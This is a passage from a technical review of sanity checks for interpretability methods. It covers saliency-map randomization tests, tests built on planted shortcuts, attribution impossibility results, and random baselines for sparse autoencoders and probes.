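"Confounding" isn't quite the right word, because both maps in the 2018 test explain the same image, and holding the image fixed already rules out the second route. The argument still holds, because training may change the maps a lot on one task and hardly at all on another, so a failure on MNIST may not carry over to other tasks.

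To find such a task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell damaged images from intact ones. (They deleted the bottom half according to the paper's text, but the top half according to a figure caption.) The Guided Backpropagation map of an intact digit now differed clearly between the trained network and a random one. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize which shape, if any, had been added, both to 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

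They also paired photographs. One photograph came from a group of five ImageNet classes that included espresso and banana, the other from a group that included baboon and payphone, and the label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the published examples, its Guided Backpropagation and plain gradient maps covered only the espresso, while the corresponding maps for a random network and for the same network before fine-tuning covered both photographs.

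The evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores. It also fits Sixt and colleagues' earlier finding that Guided Backpropagation depends on a network's early layers. The MNIST networks in these comparisons differ in all their layers, so the maps could differ because of the early layers alone. A Guided Backpropagation map might show that a network filters out baboons at an early stage without showing why it chose "espresso" over "banana".

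Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation, since both pass their version. They also concede that a carefully run test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. A method passes if its map changes on some task, and few methods would fail.

### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder and colleagues found a way for a method to do well on the test without explaining anything. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, SSIM is

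$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2m_Am_B}{C_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2+2c}{C_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average scores in the two patches, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances, and $c$ is the covariance, which is positive when pixels that score high in one patch tend to score high in the other. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. For scores between 0 and 1 they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009.

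Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed averages and a covariance that isn't negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

$$\frac{C_2}{C_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

Random numbers that are independent from pixel to pixel have a covariance of zero, so a method that returned them would get nearly the best possible score.

A small example shows how noise also helps a real method. Suppose half the pixels in a patch score 0.4 and half score 0.6, and after randomization three quarters of the pixels keep their score while the rest switch to the other score. Both maps average 0.5, so the first factor is 1. If we then add an independent random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to every pixel of both maps, the noise raises each variance by 0.03 and on average leaves the covariance unchanged.

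| Maps compared | Variance of each | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| The same with added noise | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Nothing but noise | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |

Under the usual interpretation, the noisy version is far more sensitive to the model than the original, even though the noise does not depend on the model.

Changing the measure doesn't help much. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for rank correlation. They also consider the mean squared difference between rescaled maps, where larger is better. Uncorrelated maps with an average score of zero have a value of 2 on this measure. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the values for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients were close to 2. Because real gradients resemble noise, noise may account for part of this good result.

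The theorem casts more doubt on passed randomization tests than on failed ones. Independent noise can only make two maps look less alike, so it can't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed similar. But noise probably exaggerated the gap between Guided Backpropagation and the gradient in 2018.

### What randomization leaves in place

A method may also get a high similarity score because the network itself has changed less than the experimenter thinks. Cascading randomization starts at the output, so for most of the cascade the network has the form

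$$f(x)=g(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ is the lower part with its trained weights and $g$ is the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, then no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it. A faithful map should score that pixel near zero both before and after, and these shared low scores make the two maps similar.

Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16. They left the layers up to the twelfth unchanged, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps. The surface of a lake and the grass on a golf course stayed irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and a flagstick stayed visible. When they explained the activations of layer 12 without a classifier on top, uniform areas such as the lake were already less relevant.

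Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Consider a neuron with $n_L$ large inputs and $n_S$ small ones, where every large input is at least $K$ times every small one, and give it random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large inputs together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

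That is about 6% with equal numbers of inputs and $K=5$, and 12% with four times as many small inputs. The regions that excite the last trained layer will therefore probably dominate the output of the random layers above it, and many saliency methods will highlight them again. The theorem covers a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples for whole networks.

Skip connections further complicate these tests. In a ResNet, they carry a block's input past the block and add it to the block's output, so randomizing the block leaves one path intact. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. When they split the map's relevance between the two paths, only the part that ran through the random weights looked different.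 A nearly unchanged map is correct here, because the network's output had changed little.

An unchanged map can still be a failure. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tracked the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 during the cascade in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Accuracy fell to about 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as the output layer, the first in the cascade, was randomized. A map that is supposed to explain why the network chose one class over another should therefore change at that point, even though a map of the pixels the network responds to may reasonably stay the same.

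### Guided Backpropagation in occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between occlusion tests and randomization tests. In an occlusion test, the experimenter covers the regions with the highest scores and measures how far the model's confidence falls. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy, and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which is the reverse of their order on the randomization test.

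*Hidden Monotonicity* contains a similar comparison for VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation, applied at a layer the experimenters had selected for it, beat Integrated Gradients on all six measures of faithfulness, localization and stability. One of those measures, "selectivity", is doubtful because a random map scored 3.57 on it and Integrated Gradients scored 4.84, where lower is better.

Occlusion tests have their own weaknesses. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and that covering a region in other ways gives different results. A map can also do well simply by finding the main object, since blurring that object will usually lower the model's confidence. Nie and colleagues had shown that Guided Backpropagation produces something like a clean drawing of the main object. It could therefore do well at locating the evidence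 and still be useless for explaining the choice of class. If so, the two tests don't contradict each other.

### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the parameter randomization test, which they abbreviate as MPRT, and added two new versions to Quantus.

Smooth MPRT deals with noise by averaging it away before the comparison. The experimenter makes $N$ copies of an image with a little random noise added and computes a map for each copy, once with the original network and once with the randomized one. The test then compares the two averages:

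$$q=\mathrm{SSIM}\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat e_i\right),$$

where $e_i$ and $\hat e_i$ are the maps for copy $i$ from the original and the randomized network. After trying values of $N$ up to 300, they recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that.

Smoothing strongly raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods and barely affected Guided Backpropagation, as the noise theorem would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the difference between methods therefore had some cause other than noise, or survived the averaging. Smoothing also changes what the experimenter is testing. For the plain gradient, the averaged map is SmoothGrad's map, so the score measures SmoothGrad instead.

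Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of two maps. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins, computes the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin, and measures how spread out they are by the entropy

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The result is the relative rise in entropy after the whole network has been randomized:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

If 80% of a map's pixels fall into one bin and 20% into another, the entropy is 0.50. If randomization spreads them evenly over four bins, it becomes 1.39, a rise of 177%. A map of random numbers starts with high entropy that can't rise much, so noise no longer gets a good score. The test also takes little compute, because it needs only two maps per image, and it doesn't require a decision about the order of layers.

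Entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are in the map. If randomization moved all the high scores from a cat to a dog without changing their number, the map would explain something different, but Efficient MPRT would return 0. The test also assumes that a random network's explanation should look more disordered, but Binder and colleagues give reasons why a faithful map may keep some of its structure.

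Hedström and colleagues ran Efficient MPRT on ten attribution methods and a random control, using two ImageNet classifiers and two small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method ranked first in every setting. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 result. The random control ranked lower than it did under the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each fell slightly below it in some settings, so the ranking isn't a good guide for choosing a method.

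They also measured the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results when the image or the model is disturbed slightly and different results when it is disturbed severely. They combined these properties into a score from 0 to 1 and computed it for 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods. Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine cases and Smooth MPRT in seven, so the original test was never the best, but each of the other two scored below it in four cases. No score exceeded 0.74, and in one case the three tests scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650.

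Binder and colleagues had suggested randomizing from the input upward, which destroys the strong activations first. When Hedström and colleagues tried this with the original test, every method did better and the gaps between methods shrank. Guided Backpropagation's maps, which barely change in the usual order, changed noticeably. But randomizing the early layers first can't show whether a map depends on the upper layers, which is where Guided Backpropagation fails.

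### Text and object detectors

The same method can also get different results on different kinds of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared Integrated Gradients on the image classifier Inception and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ran each test with and without the usual multiplication by the input.

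On images, leaving out the multiplication cut the SSIM after randomization almost in half. On text, it made little difference, and the explanations became dissimilar either way. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and Integrated Gradients scores every number in the list. To get one score per word, Kokhlikyan and colleagues added these up, so positive and negative scores largely canceled, which removed most of the input's influence.

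They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. This difference depends partly on the measure, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation for both, the correlation fell to around zero for images and text alike, with or without multiplying by the input. The main results come from one image and one text, though a repeat on ten examples looked similar. Their advice to compute a map both with and without the input multiplier is easy to follow and doesn't depend on these comparisons.

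Object detectors draw boxes around objects in a picture and name them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each on three detectors, with 15 images. They scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomized network's map still looked like the output of an edge detector. All four methods got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0, the most modern of the three, and 5 on the older SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two forms of Guided Backpropagation got 1 point and the two forms of Integrated Gradients got 5.

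Padmanabhan and colleagues infer that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. For Guided Backpropagation, this is because the method differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on that detector they were in effect testing the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized network produced a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM even when the pattern had shifted across the image.

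The paper also shows how much a "pass" depends on judgment. Its discussion says that all the methods pass the parameter test, because their maps changed in some respect. Its conclusion says that SSD's explanations are insensitive to randomized weights and that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the parameter and the label test. However, the experiments with shuffled labels used only an SSD detector, which passed with every method tested.

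### A yes-or-no test

Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects the explanation at all, not to compare two methods that both pass. Their recommendation keeps the part of the 2018 argument that nobody has refuted, that maps which ignore the model are unsuitable for explaining it. A difference between an SSIM of 0.2 and one of 0.3 may come from noise, smoothness or the architecture, so it is no reason to choose one method over the other.

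A yes-or-no test still needs a standard for "yes". Hedström and colleagues count any change, so all ten of their methods pass, including Guided Backpropagation. A stricter standard would depend on the map's intended use. For a map that is supposed to explain a choice between classes, the relevant step is randomizing the final layer, which Sixt and colleagues found left Guided Backpropagation unchanged. They also compared cat and dog maps for LRP, and Nie and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Guided Backpropagation. Both experiments used intact networks, so the objections to randomization don't apply to them.

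Recent papers differ in how far they address these criticisms. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) introduces a method that explains why a model places two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly, near each other or far apart. The paper tests this method with the Quantus test, randomizing layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time, which addresses the objection about order. It measures similarity only by rank correlation and treats low values as evidence of strong dependence on the model, although by the noise argument low values alone can't establish that.

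The shortened cascade in *Hidden Monotonicity* leaves the trained weights in all of VGG-16's convolutional layers unchanged. Even a faithful map should therefore keep much of its structure, so a high similarity is hard to interpret.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and adds a measure that doesn't use the maps. The paper treats an attribution method as a set of random paths from the output back to the input and compares the probabilities of these paths in two networks. The Hellinger distance between them is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if the two networks have no possible path in common. For the paper's own methods, this distance rose at the first randomized layer and stayed near the distance between two unrelated random networks, while the maps changed much less. On the image classifier ViT-B/16, the basic version of one of the new methods kept a rank correlation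 of 0.454 under full randomization, the highest among the methods compared. Image by image, the two measures were almost unrelated.

The paper accepts that the high correlation is a failure of the map and concludes that information about the weights is lost between the calculation and the picture. This conclusion helps a researcher design a better map, but someone looking at the existing map sees only the picture, not the paths behind it.

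## Tests with a known answer or a random baseline

A saliency map can change whenever the model changes and still highlight the wrong part of the image. To detect this error, an experimenter has to know which part is right. The experimenter can add a feature to the training data that gives away the label, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation identifies it. This isn't possible with a language model that has already been trained, but an experimenter can run the same explanation method on a random baseline and measure how much lower the baseline scores.

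### Backgrounds that give away the label

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut in the task of telling birds from dogs. They pasted every bird onto a picture of sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network on these images. When they showed the network backgrounds without animals, it distinguished sky from bamboo 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut.

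A correct map for this network should highlight the background and leave out the animal. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two versions of this correct map. The first version gives all the weight to the background. Thirteen methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70 with it, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second version is the method's own map of the empty background with the shape of the animal cut out. Every method scored at least 0.78 with this version.

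Those higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem. An edge detector would also score well, because it outlines the same bamboo whether or not a dog is in front of it. The paper calibrates its scores against random noise, which scores almost exactly zero. Maps from a network that had never learned the shortcut would be a stricter baseline.

The maps were less useful for finding other bugs. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same image from a network that had learned its correct label and a network that had learned the wrong one. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would hardly help to find mislabeled images. They also gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 with those of a network trained on clothing, but a rank correlation of about 0.001. The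 two networks ranked the pixels in unrelated ways, but a person looking at the maps might not notice.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The model that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients, and some participants still recommended it. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mostly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to dogs, since people can't check predictions in a field they don't know.

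### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

Everyone who computed those scores knew about the bamboo, but a developer usually doesn't know what shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it uses a hospital's tag in the image.

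They planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, always in one class $j$. To measure whether a trained model $f$ relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had not put in that class:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x\text{ with the signal})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big).$$

They treated models that scored above 0.85 as defective, and models that scored below 0.1 for every signal and class as clean. This makes the design strong because it establishes what a model relies on without using any explanation method.

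The next table gives the SSIM between a method's map of an image with the tag and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, clean model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

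Adding the tag hardly ever moves a clean model's prediction to the tag's class, yet the clean model's maps highlight the tag almost as strongly as the maps of models that rely on it. For the gradient on dog photographs, they highlight it slightly more. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't show that the model relies on it. Guided Backpropagation fails the 2018 randomization test but came closest to the ideal map, which fits the suspicion that it highlights whatever stands out in a picture. Every method did poorly with the blurred background, even though the experimenters knew what to look for.

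To simulate a user who doesn't suspect the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps of ordinary images without it. Guided Backpropagation's maps of hand X-rays had an SSIM of 0.75, so they would give users little warning. The gradient maps had an SSIM of only 0.37, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. But noise lowers SSIM, and the maps of two clean networks trained separately might differ as much. More fundamentally, no map can highlight a tag in an image that doesn't contain one.

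The 2022 study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Among participants who didn't know about the possible shortcuts, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the clean model a median rating of 4 and the defective one a median of 3, which is doubtful rather than negative. Those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Among participants who did know, only those who used TCAV rejected the defective model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user defines, so it suits someone who already suspects a specific problem.

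*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* and its 2022 successor cover image classifiers and a few artificial signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) extends their design with a measure that is comparable across all types of explanation, and argues that some types may detect unsuspected shortcuts after all. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) warns that a method that finds the known answer in one dataset may not find it in another. A failure on an easy planted tag is therefore more informative than a success, since real shortcuts are probably harder to see.

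### Clinicians' outlines

Some medical datasets include clinicians' outlines of the disease, which can also serve as the right answer. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used two sets of chest X-rays, one for COVID-19 and one for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and a set of pet photographs. They trained 11 networks and made maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. One of their measures combines the share of a map's positive scores that fall inside the outline with the share of its negative scores that fall outside.

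In most comparisons, larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Pretraining usually improved the predictions without consistently improving the match with the outlines. In some cases a network predicted well while almost none of the map's weight fell where it should.

These scores also need a baseline. The outlines cover 18.1% of the average COVID-19 image and 1.4% of the average pneumothorax image, so a map that places its positive scores at random would put about those percentages of them inside the outlines. A result of 10% would be about seven times the level expected by chance for pneumothorax, but only about half that level for COVID-19.

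An outline marks where the disease is, but the network may be using evidence elsewhere in the image. Suppose an accurate network relies on the hospital tag. A faithful map would highlight the tag and score zero, while a method that highlights the lungs in every X-ray would score well and hide the defect. A low score can therefore mean a bad map or a model that uses other evidence, and nobody can tell which from the score. Sometimes the evidence has no specific location. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave traces all over an image.

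Cedro and Chlebus define explanation quality as agreement with the outline. This definition is clear, but it does not measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. The planted tag avoids this problem because the experimenters first showed that the model used it.

### A proof that some attributions can't answer "what if"

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on using feature attributions to infer how a model's output would respond to a small change in one feature. For example, a user might want to know whether a higher credit score would help a particular loan applicant. The theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

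Write $\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)$ for the score of feature $j$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $\mu$ a distribution of baseline inputs. Completeness is the property that Integrated Gradients has, except that the scores now add up to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(X)$, where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over baseline inputs $X$ drawn from $\mu$. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-variable functions, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Together the two properties leave only one possible score for such a model:

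$$\Phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}f_j(X_j).$$

This score depends on the values of $f_j$ at the input and at the baseline. It doesn't measure the slope at the input, which the loan applicant needs.

Two features are enough to see the consequence. Let the model be $g(x_1)+x_2$, the input $(2,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$.

| $g(x_1)$ | Output | Attributions | Effect of raising $x_1$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
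| $x_1$ | 3 | (2, 1) | output rises |
| $3x_1-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ | 3 | (2, 1) | output falls |
| $2x_1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ | 3 | (2, 1) | no change |
| $-x_1+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ | 1 | (0, 1) | output rises |

The top three models have the same output and attributions, but they respond to $x_1$ in three different ways. In the bottom row, $x_1$ gets a score of zero although the output depends on it. The plain gradient is correct in every row (1, −1, 0 and 1).

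The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline distribution must put some probability outside the interval around $x_j$ that the user is asking about, which a black baseline image nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior inside the interval with suitable straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for linear models the user can answer the question from the attributions.

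Under these assumptions, any two local behaviors can occur in models that have the same attributions. Suppose one model's output falls and the other's rises, and a user who sees the attributions answers "falls" with probability $t$. The answer is right with probability $t$ for the falling model and $1-t$ for the rising one. The user's average accuracy across the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as for someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin.

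This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also show average-case failures, in theory for random polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The bottom row of the table shows why a value near zero doesn't imply no effect.

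Their alternative is to query the model directly by changing the feature and looking at the output. The spurious score for the hospital tag is one such query. This approach requires the user to specify exactly what change matters, and a complete and linear attribution may then add little.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result. It argues that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions if these contain one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead.

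### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers who want to describe the inside of a language model often use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite another model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. The encoder decides when a latent is active, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat x$.

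Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Explained variance measures how closely $\hat x$ matches $x$, with 1 as a perfect match. For an automatic interpretability score, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description. A language model then uses this description to predict where the latent is active in other passages.

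Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the 2018 randomization test to these scores. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word), and others had random embeddings too. As a control, they took the trained model and gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so the vectors no longer identified the tokens.

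The interpretability scores for trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. In one earlier experiment, interpretability scores also separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and in another, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The result therefore depends on the size of the model and the data.

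The scores for random networks are accurate. A random transformer's activations still contain information about the input word, so a latent may respond to one particular word, and a description such as "active on the word *the*" would be correct. A good description is therefore not evidence that the model learned something.

To see whether the latents differed in kind, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one spreads its activity over different tokens. They used entropy, as Efficient MPRT does, but computed it from each token's share of the latent's total activation. It is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but generally stayed lower in the random ones, so the random models' latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Entropy alone doesn't measure quality, because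 the control with meaningless tokens had high entropy throughout. A latent that is both easy to describe and active on many different tokens is better evidence of learning than one with only a high interpretability score.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both a known answer and a random baseline in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For the known answer, they created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder and counted how many of the directions each one recovered.

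When some directions occurred far more often than others, as in real models, all four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

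In the uneven case, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common directions. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 7–9% of directions account for roughly 50–59% of all activity. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance and still miss nearly all the rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about most. This explanation doesn't apply to the even case. TopK's success there shows that the directions could be found, but the other three autoencoders reached a good reconstruction without finding them.

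For the random baselines, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the decoder's directions and another fixed the encoder's. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma. Probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as a text's sentiment, with 0.50 as chance. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can switch the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan while its output for the language spoken there stays French.

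| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for its baselines and 0.90 for trained autoencoders. It concludes that the baselines match the trained autoencoders and that current scores can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

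"Match" is too strong a word, because the close results come mostly from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted range of any latent. But a latent can be useful without lying that close to the feature, and a cosine of 0.6 is about thirty times the typical value for two random directions. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of about 0.31, the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the causal editing score to 0.68, so the extra freedom explains only part of the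 result.

The interpretability score also depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder had a fully trained encoder, so their latents could still learn interpretable patterns. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, which is surprisingly high for random patterns but far from a match.

In the paper's significance tests, which used three training runs per version, the trained autoencoders came out ahead in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. On layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, so the causal editing test hardly distinguishes the versions there.

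Defenders of autoencoders might object that testing latents one at a time is unfair because several latents represent a concept together. When Korznikov and colleagues used five latents per probe, the best baseline was 3.0% to 7.9% behind the trained autoencoder, which they consider a small gap. At the upper end, accuracy was 0.900 for the autoencoder and 0.829 for the baseline, so the baseline's error rate was 17% rather than 10%. These results give the objection some support. The more cautious conclusion still holds, since a probing score of 0.69 means little to a reader who doesn't know that a random decoder gets the same score.

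### Scores that do separate trained from untrained

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used untrained autoencoders to test the scores themselves. They worked with image models, for which people have labeled attributes such as "striped belly" in thousands of pictures. Of the scores they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

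To compute their matching score, Klotz and colleagues search for a small group of latents that are active on the same images where an attribute appears. Suppose ten images show a striped belly, and one latent is active on five of them and another on the other five. Each latent alone has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.67. If the attribute counts as detected whenever either latent is active, the pair has a score of 1. The search adds one latent at a time and stops when the next doesn't improve the score. Accidental matches are more likely in a large dictionary, so they subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder gets from the same search.

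Klotz and colleagues' other score uses pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, such as a solid or a striped belly. It measures whether the latents matched to that attribute switch on when it appears and off when it disappears. Larger dictionaries improved the matching but tended to make the latents respond worse to these changes, so they recommend moderate sizes.

These results make the failures of earlier scores look less like a fault of autoencoders in general. They don't settle the matter for language models, where changing a single attribute of a text is a different problem. Human labels have the same limitation here as clinicians' outlines, because a latent can respond correctly to stripes even if the image model never uses them.

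### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise give about 50 false positives.

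*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) argues that explanations of neural networks have the same problem. The experimenters fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with completely random weights, then looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Many correlations were "significant" without a correction. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

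A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as the paper says, but not the probe's success, which is real. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, and a classifier can learn from the scrambled version that "awful" goes with bad reviews. It would be wrong to conclude from the probe's success that BERT had computed the sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

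- Estimation error: the result would change with another sample or random seed, or comes from uncorrected tests.
- Misspecification: no explanation of the permitted kind fits the model well.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read off a property and reports that the model uses it.

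The random BERT combines estimation error with a mismatch between measurement and claim. For such cases the paper proposes a test against random networks. The researcher computes a score $T$ for the trained model and for $B$ randomized copies, and then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

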